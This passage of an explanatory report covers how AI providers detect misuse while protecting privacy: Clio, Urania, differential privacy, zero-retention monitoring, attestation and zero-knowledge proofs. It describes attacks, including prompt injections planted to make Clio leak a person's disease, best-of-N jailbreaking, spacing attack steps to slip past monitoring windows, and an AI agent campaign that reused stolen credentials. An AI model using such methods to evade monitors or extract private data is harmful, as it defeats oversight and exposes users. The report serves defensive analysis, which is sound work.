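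The reporting provisions in Bill C-34 partly follow that advice, but the bill's penalties could still produce the result he fears. *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an Epoch Times article on the website of a Canadian civil liberties group, notes that fines could reach 3 percent of a company's global revenue. If a company risks a large fine for missing a threat and little for reporting an innocent user, it will tend to report too many people. A penalty for careless reports would reduce over-reporting, though it might also make staff hesitate to report real threats.

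### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of government requests for user data that the company received in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's report for the previous six months also shows how many of that period's requests led the company to hand over data.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Share that led to disclosure | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
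| Non-content, such as names and payment details | 224 | 65% | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and files | 75 | 83% | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 10% | 28 |

All three types at least roughly doubled, but the numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI disclosed data for only one in ten emergency requests, which suggests that it does not hand over data just because an official calls a case urgent. Its policy on government data requests requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI counts US national security requests separately and is allowed to publish only a range for them, which was 0 to 249.

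These figures cover cases in which a government approached OpenAI, so they exclude cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the company had to decide whether to approach the police. In February O'Leary promised work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but the published figures for January to June do not include a count of such reports.

OpenAI does count its reports of child sexual abuse material and child endangerment. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 to the CyberTipline, run by an American child protection centre that passes reports to the police. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, so the total is not a count of offenders. It also can't replace a count of violent threats, because software can match many abuse images against known files, while identifying a threat usually requires someone to judge what the writer meant.

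Error rates are harder to find. OpenAI publishes separate reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires companies to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy. An average across all violations would be a poor measure of accuracy on threats of violence, because a system can be very accurate on spam but poor at distinguishing a plan for violence from a story about it.

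Regulators have had trouble getting more detail. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the shooter. The company did not comply, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

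Even with full access, an auditor could measure false reports much more easily than missed threats. In the example with a billion users, the provider sends the police 829 reports, and an auditor could follow up every one. But the first reviewers also dismissed 90 dangerous users along with about 990,000 innocent ones. If the auditor read 3,000 of these dismissed cases at random, they would have about a 76 percent chance of finding none of the 90. The auditor could instead open test accounts, type scripted threats and count how many the provider catches. This would measure recall without exposing any real user's conversations, although scripted threats may be easier to recognise than real ones.

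## Summarising many conversations without exposing any one

A provider can study how people use its AI system without having staff read individual conversations. Software can sort large numbers of conversations into groups and describe each group in a sentence or two. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents a system, now called Anthropic Insights, that does this for Anthropic's Claude.

### From one conversation to a cluster

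Suppose a user pastes in an email from Anna Kowalski, who says a shop charged her card twice, and asks Claude to draft a reply. Clio processes the conversation in five stages:

1. A small model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other personal details, so it might write: "The user asked for help replying to a complaint about a double charge."
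2. Clio converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups descriptions with similar embeddings into clusters.
3. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster, plus some from other clusters for contrast. It writes a title and a short summary, again without personal details. The title here might be "Write replies to customer complaints".
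5. Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that fail. A summary passes with a 3, which means that its details might narrow the possible people down to a few thousand.

Analysts see the titles, summaries and counts but not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider can summarise far more conversations than its staff could read.

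To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94 percent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it put 84 percent under the right topic. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with such subjects, which also made the artificial chats worse.

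Clio's privacy test used 5,000 real conversations, with a model as the judge. By its ratings, about 10 percent of the conversations contained private information, as did 1.5 percent of Clio's descriptions of them. Every cluster summary scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, where 5 is the most private. The judge had earlier rated 1,237 test summaries, roughly half of which contained invented private details, and was correct on about 98 percent of them. The privacy test did not include deliberate attempts to make Clio reveal private information.

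Cluster sizes are a poor measure of how often people break a rule. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that the summaries tend to exaggerate harm. If the set question is what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will find a problem even when there was none. To measure how common a behaviour is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and counting how many fall into each.

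Privacy also makes mistakes harder to notice. In one study, Anthropic withheld all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading summaries. The outside researchers could not check the summaries against the conversations.

### Summaries that quote

A summary is much more likely to leak if it quotes conversations. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted unique strings, such as fake email addresses, in about 60 percent of 3,000 artificial conversations, then ran the conversations through a much simpler system than Clio. When the system summarised each cluster by quoting examples, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

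Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything in the summaries that looked like an identifier. This eliminated the leaks but reduced the number of published clusters by 41 percent, from 54 to 32. All 32 remaining clusters still contained planted strings, so a minimum size alone would not have made them safe. The planted strings were easy to catch because the deletion step's patterns included their formats. The step would have missed a description that identified someone without naming them.

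### Coordinated abuse and faulty classifiers

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, with two of the protections removed. These safety runs keep small clusters and skip the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio" and says that employees have no access to raw conversations in research runs.

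Research runs can still contribute to enforcement. Anthropic (2026) says that when a run reveals violations, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team, which can then look for the same pattern with its own tools.

Clio's safety runs have found abuse that no check on single conversations could have caught. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together to produce spam, and banned them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not usually ban people for a single violation of that kind, but it banned these accounts for acting together. Clio also revealed accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these groups varied their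 text enough to evade simple text matching, but Clio still caught them because it groups conversations by meaning.

Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone, and authorised staff read conversations before it acts against accounts, as they do with other flags. Using clusters to find a group therefore reduces the number of people whose conversations staff read, but staff still read some.

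Clio has also exposed errors in Anthropic's classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and compared the average score in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and programming questions related to security. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 percent of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

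The security questions matter for the rule against attacks, since people doing permitted security work are likely to ask many of them. An analyst can spot this kind of error from a cluster's title and flag rate without learning who asked. The comparison depends on the model's scores being correct, but their correlation with human ratings was 0.84 on 200 conversations, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the scores.

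### Recovering one person's medical history

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested in *CLIOPATRA* whether an outsider could make Clio reveal one person's secret. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's own system. In each of 100 tests, they added a different artificial medical chat to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The simulated attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease in their medical history. The attacker could read Clio's published summaries and add conversations to the data.

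The attacker planted chats that resembled the target's so that Clio would cluster them together. These chats were numerous enough to reach the minimum cluster size, so fake chats satisfied the rule meant to hide the target among real ones. The planted chats also steered the models towards including medical details in the summary, using prompt injections, the kind of hidden instruction that ICML put in its papers.

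The table shows the results for an attacker who answers only when a summary appears to reveal the disease.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for whom the attacker gave an answer | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's main figure of 65 percent comes from the Qwen models, but Anthropic runs Clio on Claude. With Claude, the attacker recovered the disease of 17 targets in 100 and gave no wrong answers, though with so few answers the true precision could be as low as 84 percent. A language model guessing from age, gender and symptom alone got 22 percent of targets right, but an attacker relying on it could not tell which guesses were correct.

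The attack was much weaker on larger datasets, because the planted chats were less likely to be in the target's cluster. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on 26 percent of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8 percent in one of 10,000 and 2 percent in one of 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even 2 percent is a serious breach, since the attacker can be confident about those people.

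Across the four families of models, 163 summaries revealed a target's disease. Clio's final privacy check flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score. The checking model often reasoned that age, gender and a medical condition are too general to identify anyone. That is true if the reader is a stranger, but this attacker already knows who the target is and only needs to learn the disease.

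The method also worked on data that employers commonly restrict. In a smaller test with Claude models, the attacker recovered the API key from 56 of 100 artificial programming chats. Each chat included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it easier to extract.

### Anthropic's reply and the August audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the overall risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and described defences it was exploring, such as better filtering of personal details and tighter limits on access to Clio.

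In August 2026 Anthropic announced the results of a pilot that opened Clio to outside researchers. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received only aggregated results, which Anthropic also published. Anthropic staff read every summary before sharing anything, and altered or removed fewer than 5 percent.

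Anthropic also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the summary contained wording specific to that software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since the link revealed nothing about a particular person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

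The company thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to plant them. The conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight cluster and get past human reviewers.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test their attack, because the Imperial team worked from finished results and could not plant anything beforehand. They add that outside researchers, or people who know them, might have a motive and know about a study in advance. Anthropic's appendix covers an outsider who plants chats and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not a researcher who does both. Annamalai and colleagues also developed a stealthier attack, which hides the disease in a harmless-looking summary that a human reviewer might approve.

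Random sampling is probably the strongest of Anthropic's defences. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand and the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker would have to plant about 50,000 chats to get 50 into the sample. The target's chat would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, however many chats the attacker planted. An attack on a chosen person is therefore very unlikely to succeed, but this protection comes from the small sample, not from the models that are supposed to remove private details.

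### A limit on what one conversation can change

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on how well a model follows instructions. It limits how much any one record can affect what a method publishes. The method must include some randomness, usually noise added to its counts. Let D be a set of conversations, and D′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. A method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

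Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more protection. One conversation can make any result at most 4 percent more likely if ε is 0.04, and up to 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1. The second number, δ (delta), is a very small amount by which a result's probability may exceed the limit set by ε, and some methods set it to zero. When both numbers are small, someone reading the results learns almost the same thing whether or not a particular conversation was in the data.

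The spinner survey described earlier meets this definition. Someone who has broken the rule answers "yes" 75 percent of the time and someone who hasn't does so 25 percent of the time, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. That survey adds noise to every answer, but an organisation that already holds the data can add noise once, to the total, and lose much less accuracy. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 divided by ε. With an ε of 0.04, a count would typically be off by about 35, which hardly matters if the true count is 10,000 but hides a count of 1.

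Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe *Urania*, a Google system that applies this idea to chatbot conversations. Urania adds noise when calculating the centres of its clusters and when counting the conversations in each one, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

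The guarantee holds whatever happens to the noisy results afterwards, so it does not depend on how the last model behaves. A prompt injection could influence which keywords the first model picks, but it could not make the summary quote a client's letter.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with the diseases as its keywords. With Claude models and an ε of 25, 48 percent of the attacker's answers were correct, compared with 100 percent against Clio, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary. At an ε of 50, 65 percent were correct with Claude and 100 percent with Qwen. Both values of ε are far too large to give meaningful protection in theory. Peter Kairouz helped develop both the attack and Urania, so the comparison is not independent.

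### What the noise removes

Noise makes the summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of a simplified copy of Clio on the same public conversations. The table gives the combined budget for all of Urania's steps, including the choice of keywords.

| Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability | Share of topics that Urania still covered |
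|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. The remaining summaries were not obviously worse, and a language model comparing the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time. The main loss was whole topics, and Liu and colleagues could not tell which kinds of conversation disappeared. Even the strictest setting gives a weak guarantee, since a factor of 148 means the summaries could still reveal a lot about a conversation.

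A much larger dataset can be summarised with a much smaller privacy budget, because the noise needed to hide one conversation does not grow with the number of conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. All their published statistics together used an ε of at most 0.04. They reported about 800 clusters, such as floor plans and restaurant menus, without looking at any images or prompts. They found, for example, that nearly 80 percent of conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people.

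*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the lost detail. Its method has a language model suggest categories that are probably in the data but too rare to show through the noise, then sorts conversations into them. On WildChat, its answers to factual questions about the dataset were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier private method. Chen and colleagues exclude questions about individual records, which they call "inherently less compatible with privacy".

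### Why the guarantee also hides a lone misuser

Suppose an analyst raises an alarm whenever the published results suggest that someone is planning an attack. When nobody is, the alarm still goes off 1 percent of the time because of the noise. If the data then includes one conversation that really does plan an attack, the inequality limits the chance of an alarm:

recall ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

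With an ε of 0.04 and a δ of zero, recall can be at most 1.04 percent, so the alarm is almost useless. A cleverer analyst can't do better, because the inequality holds for every possible way of reading the results. An ε of 5 would allow a recall of 100 percent, but only because it doesn't guarantee the user much privacy.

A group of related conversations is easier to detect than a single one. For k related conversations, the factor in the formula becomes e^(k × ε). To catch a group 90 percent of the time with the same 1 percent false alarm rate, an analyst using a budget of ε = 0.04 would need at least 113 related conversations, which a spam network could easily produce.

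Urania's guarantee protects each conversation individually, so it gives much less protection to someone who has hundreds of them. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work. That protection would also hide a person who broke the rules hundreds of times.

Clio isn't backed by such a theorem, but it has a similar limitation. Tamkin and colleagues write that it cannot identify an isolated case of extreme misuse, or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. One user's descriptions of gun violence, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, might be grouped into a larger cluster of violent fiction and missed. Safety runs keep small clusters, but they still look for patterns across many conversations.

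An employer can often publish a breach rate with little loss of accuracy. In the earlier example, a firm's scanner flags 2,890 of 200,000 daily prompts. Suppose the firm counts at most 20 prompts per employee and adds enough noise to protect each person's whole day with an ε of 1. The count would typically be off by about 28, or 1 percent. A department that pasted claim forms into a chatbot hundreds of times a day would still stand out. For a ten-person team with three flags, the same noise would make the figure meaningless.

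The published count could not show whether any one employee had pasted in a client's letter.

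## Detecting misuse in records the provider cannot read

Under zero data retention (ZDR), an AI provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Banks and other regulated businesses often want this arrangement. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare the request with earlier ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said that serious misuse could go undetected as a result. Anthropic first required customers to let it keep their data for a month. Later in the year, both companies introduced systems in which software compares a customer's requests without letting the provider's staff read them.

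### Misuse spread over many requests

Cross-request analysis means looking for misuse in patterns across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may reveal preparations for an attack.

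Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are ten times as likely as other users to ask each of the three questions. After one question, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 0.1 percent. After all three, the odds are 1/9,999 × 10 × 10 × 10, or about 1 to 10, which is a chance of about one in eleven. This calculation treats the questions as independent. In practice, a security tester might well ask all three, so the true chance would be lower. Even at one in eleven, most accounts that fit the pattern are innocent.

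Other attacks rely on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation had a 1 percent chance, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95 percent of the time. Software that keeps no record of earlier prompts could not detect the repetition.

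Under some ZDR arrangements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. It could therefore notice an account that triggers 300 flags. But this wouldn't help with Houze's attacker, whose questions might not trigger any.

Stolen passwords and API keys cause a similar problem, because a thief's individual requests can look ordinary and stand out only against the customer's usual traffic. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the problem. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

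### The 30-day rule and its replacement

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts to its most capable models, and the models' responses, for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform, even to customers with zero data retention (ZDR). By default, no employee could read the data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in limited circumstances, for example if software had flagged it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its software had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* refers customers to a technical white paper on these controls.

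In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic still considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic did not explain why it needed 30 days rather than, say, ten.

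Many customers accepted the reasoning but still could not use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another company store its sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers, change its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some businesses also hold material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They had no objection to human review of flagged conversations but wanted their own staff to do it.

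The GDPR allows a company to store data if it has a lawful basis and keeps no more than it needs, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is too sweeping when it says that storing the data violated the GDPR. The Next Web's description of retention by the provider as "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR is more accurate.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company agreed with Anthropic that some risks show only across several interactions, but said that compulsory retention conflicted with many organisations' security obligations and commitments to the people they serve. According to The Next Web, the *Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic customers who disliked the 30-day rule.

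Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. It also gave eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models until the new system was ready, which took another 12 weeks. By Anthropic's reasoning, it could not have detected attacks spread over many requests from those customers during those weeks. The company apparently judged the risk tolerable for a while to keep their business.

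### What was available by December

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). The beta covers customers who use Claude directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft's service is still to come.

OpenAI's progress is harder to establish. In August it was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers and planned a wider rollout for September. It has since added a section on Private Safety Processing to its developer documentation. TMTPost's late-November news item *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* describes it as one of two parts of a business package called Private Intelligence. The other part, Private Inference, isolates customers' data while a model processes it. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a few customers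 on 25 November.

OpenAI also promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing in September, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. Without it, outsiders must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how the system works.

Neither system covers ordinary consumer accounts. Anthropic stored consumers' conversations before June, and OpenAI did not change its data settings for users of its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. If an employee pastes a client's letter into a personal account, neither her employer's ZDR agreement nor these newer protections apply.

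Even for businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps images flagged because they may show child sexual abuse and has staff review them. It does this because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material.

### Who holds and reads the records

Suppose a bank uses Claude with every option in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards switched on, and one of its software engineers is preparing an attack.

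1. The engineer sends a request, and the model processes it in readable form.
2. The prompt and response go into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's key.
3. Automated software reads the recent records together. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a password or key.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
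5. The bank's security team looks up the conversations in its own storage, decides whether the alert is correct and reports back to Anthropic.

In OpenAI's design, the customer also receives the full alert, but OpenAI automatically learns the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that with its original rule, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

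| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of records | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's in a planned option | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Encryption keys | The customer's only if it is eligible and opts in | The customer's | The customer's, if it chooses |
| Who runs the software that reads them | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google's service |
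| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer in full, OpenAI in brief | The customer |
| What the provider's staff can learn | The content of flagged conversations | Category and severity | What the customer reports back |
| Handling of disputed flags | Anthropic's reviewers read the conversation | The customer can appeal and share content | The customer's team reviews the flag |

The provider's software has to decrypt the records to read them, so the customer's key does not keep it out. The key does let the bank log each time the software opens its storage and, in principle, withdraw access. But the log can't show what the software did with the text afterwards. Someone who could change the software might make it copy conversations elsewhere, so the promise that no employee can read them also depends on how the provider controls its own software.

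### Software still reads everything

These systems reduce what people at the provider can read, but not what its software examines. Suppose a company sends 200,000 prompts a day, or 6 million in 30 days, and the software flags one in 10,000. The software would examine all 6 million under both Anthropic's June rule and the new system. Anthropic's reviewers could have read the 600 flagged prompts under the June rule, whereas the new system sends them to the company's own security team.

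People may therefore read as many conversations in total as before. The company clearly benefits from the change, since its secrets stay in-house. Its employees may see it differently, because some people, like some of Song and colleagues' interviewees, would rather have a stranger read their conversations than someone they know.

The company also ends up with an archive of its employees' conversations that it might not otherwise have kept. Before the launch, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that deciding where to store a compulsory copy is different from deciding whether one should exist. The Stack likewise notes that customers control how and where they store the data, but still have to store it for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

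If the archive covers nearly all AI use by named employees, it is pervasive monitoring even though the provider keeps nothing. The employer could search the archive for client data or complaints about a manager, although Anthropic's software searches for neither. The employer can reduce this risk by restricting access to the archive, deleting old records promptly and forbidding searches for other purposes. Anthropic's design lets the employer set the access rules, so employees' privacy depends largely on their employer.

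Ordinary text is cheap to store. At 10 kilobytes for each prompt and response, 6 million exchanges take up 60 gigabytes, which costs a dollar or two a month at typical cloud prices. AI agents can generate far more text. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but the customer has to review the alerts. If each of the 600 alerts took ten minutes, the company's security team would spend 100 hours a month on them.

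### When the customer is the misuser

Sending the alert to the customer works well if the culprit is a single employee, a thief using a stolen key or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. The bank wants to stop all three and knows things Anthropic doesn't, such as whether the engineer was running an authorised security test.

Alerting the customer works badly if the whole company is a front for an attack, or if the person who receives the alerts is the attacker. The attacker would then learn from the alert that the software had noticed something. A determined attacker could also use a few test accounts to learn which patterns trigger alerts and avoid them. Anthropic's September announcement does not explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert or falsely reports that it was harmless.

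OpenAI has more protection against this, because it receives its own signal and can close an account without the customer's help. But it would have to decide without reading anything. If only one flagged account in eleven belonged to an attacker, as in the example above, closing all of them would cut off ten honest customers for each attacker. If OpenAI waited for each customer to explain, the attacker would have more time. The severity rating helps only if it distinguishes attackers from honest customers.

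Both companies offer these systems only to eligible customers, so they can also try to screen out misusers before they get access. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers. The risk is greater when the customer is a software company that resells access to thousands of smaller businesses, whose staff the provider has never vetted.

A dishonest customer who controls the storage could also delete or edit records before the software reads them. The provider could detect this without keeping any text if, when it processed each request, it hashed the record together with the previous record's hash and kept the result. If a record were later deleted or altered, the customer's records would no longer match the provider's hashes. Neither company described such a safeguard when it announced its system.

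Attackers can also spread their steps out over time. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of recent traffic, and Help Net Security notes that the company has not disclosed the window's length. If it were 30 days, someone who took one step every 20 days would never have more than two steps in it. An attack with five steps would take 80 days, which many attackers would find too slow, though a patient spy might be willing to wait.

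### Finding false alarms without reading them

A provider normally finds out how often its detection software is wrong by having staff read the records it flags. When staff can't read them, the provider depends on what its customers choose to report.

Suppose the software sends 100 alerts, and customers report on 40 of them and say 30 were false alarms. The provider knows nothing about the other 60, so the share of false alarms could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. The reported alerts may also be unrepresentative, because a business has a reason to complain about a false alarm but may prefer to keep quiet about a real attack by its own employee. Auditing a random sample of alerts would give a better estimate, provided customers had agreed in advance to let an independent reviewer see the conversations.

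Appeals have a similar weakness. OpenAI lets customers share content to show that flagged activity was legitimate, but a dishonest customer could share only the harmless parts or edit the text. The chain of hashes described above would let the provider check that the shared records were complete and genuine.

Missed attacks are harder to count, because a customer that receives no alert usually has nothing to report. The provider can send scripted attacks through test accounts and measure its software's errors on consumer conversations, which its staff can review. But those results may not apply to a bank, whose engineers probably ask many more legitimate questions about security flaws than typical consumers do. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the stored data to train its classifiers, so false alarms at the bank won't automatically improve them.

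### Checking which program reads the data

Confidential computing can give a customer stronger evidence than a promise that only approved software reads its records. It runs a program in a protected part of a computer, where the hardware encrypts the program's memory so that the computer's administrators cannot read it.

The customer also needs evidence that the right program is running there. This evidence, called attestation, works as follows:

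1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it. Changing even one character of the program would produce a different hash.
2. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the number with a secret key that can be traced to its manufacturer.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
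5. If they match, the customer's system releases the key to its records to that program, and to nothing else.

To detect misuse, the approved program could read a bank's conversations and send out only alerts. If an employee of the provider changed the program to copy conversations, its hash would change, and the bank's system would refuse to release the key.

In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such methods give stronger and more auditable guarantees than company policy alone, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI's Private Inference uses attestation to protect data while a model is running. But OpenAI's August preview of Private Safety Processing did not mention attestation for the software that looks for misuse.

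A matching hash is only useful if someone trustworthy has examined the program. Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for processing AI requests from its devices. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect and records its hashes in a public log. A device sends a request only to a server whose attested software appears in the log. An AI provider would be more reluctant to publish its misuse detector, because attackers could study it. The provider could instead show the detector to an independent auditor, who would publish the approved hash.

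The auditor would have to repeat this after every update. Providers may want to change their detectors within hours of discovering a new kind of attack, but a thorough audit could take weeks. If customers let the provider use unaudited versions in an emergency, they lose the guarantee when a malicious change would be easiest to hide.

The auditor must also examine what the program sends out. Suppose each alert has one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels. Those 100 combinations are enough to encode any of the 95 ordinary keyboard characters, so a malicious program could leak a 20-character password in 20 alerts. An auditor who reads the code might find the leak, and a limit on the number of alerts would slow it down. An alert that includes a written summary of the suspected misuse could leak much more.

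The hardware has weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems that had passed attestation. Someone with such a key could forge an attestation for an unprotected program. The attack requires physical access to the server. That is difficult for an outside hacker to get but not for the company that runs the data centre, which may be the party the customer is trying to guard against.

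Confidential computing doesn't slow AI models down much. In a 2024 benchmark by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, it added less than 10 percent to the processing time of most queries on one type of Nvidia chip. The auditing and emergency procedures are likely to be the harder part.

### Proving that a hidden message follows a rule

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that hidden data satisfies a rule without revealing anything else about the data. The person who wrote the message produces the proof, so nobody has to trust special hardware or give a program access to the message.

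In 2022, Paul Grubbs and colleagues applied this idea to network filters, in a design they called zero-knowledge middleboxes. A middlebox is a device on a network, such as an office gateway, that inspects passing traffic. One of their examples is a network that blocks certain websites. Before a computer visits a site, it looks up the site's name, and if it encrypts this query the gateway cannot tell whether the site is on the blocklist. The gateway could demand that users give up encryption. Grubbs and colleagues instead have the user's computer attach a proof to each query. It proves three things:

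1. It has decrypted this message with the same key that it agreed with the server at the start of the connection. Otherwise, a cheat might find another key that made the message appear innocent.
2. The decrypted message contains a query for a particular name, which stays hidden.
3. That name is not on the blocklist. If the list is in alphabetical order, the computer can show that the name falls between two neighbouring entries, without revealing which two.

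The gateway checks the proof and forwards the query only if the proof is valid. A valid proof shows that the name is not on the list without revealing the name to the gateway. The server that answers the query needs no changes.

In the 2022 tests, the gateway took 2 to 5 milliseconds to check a proof, but the user's computer took several seconds to create one and sometimes had to store hundreds of megabytes. A 2024 successor called Zombie cut the delay per query to less than 300 milliseconds, partly by doing most of the work while the connection is idle. Zombie can also prove that a message does not match a given text pattern, which is the kind of check that simple data loss prevention rules use.

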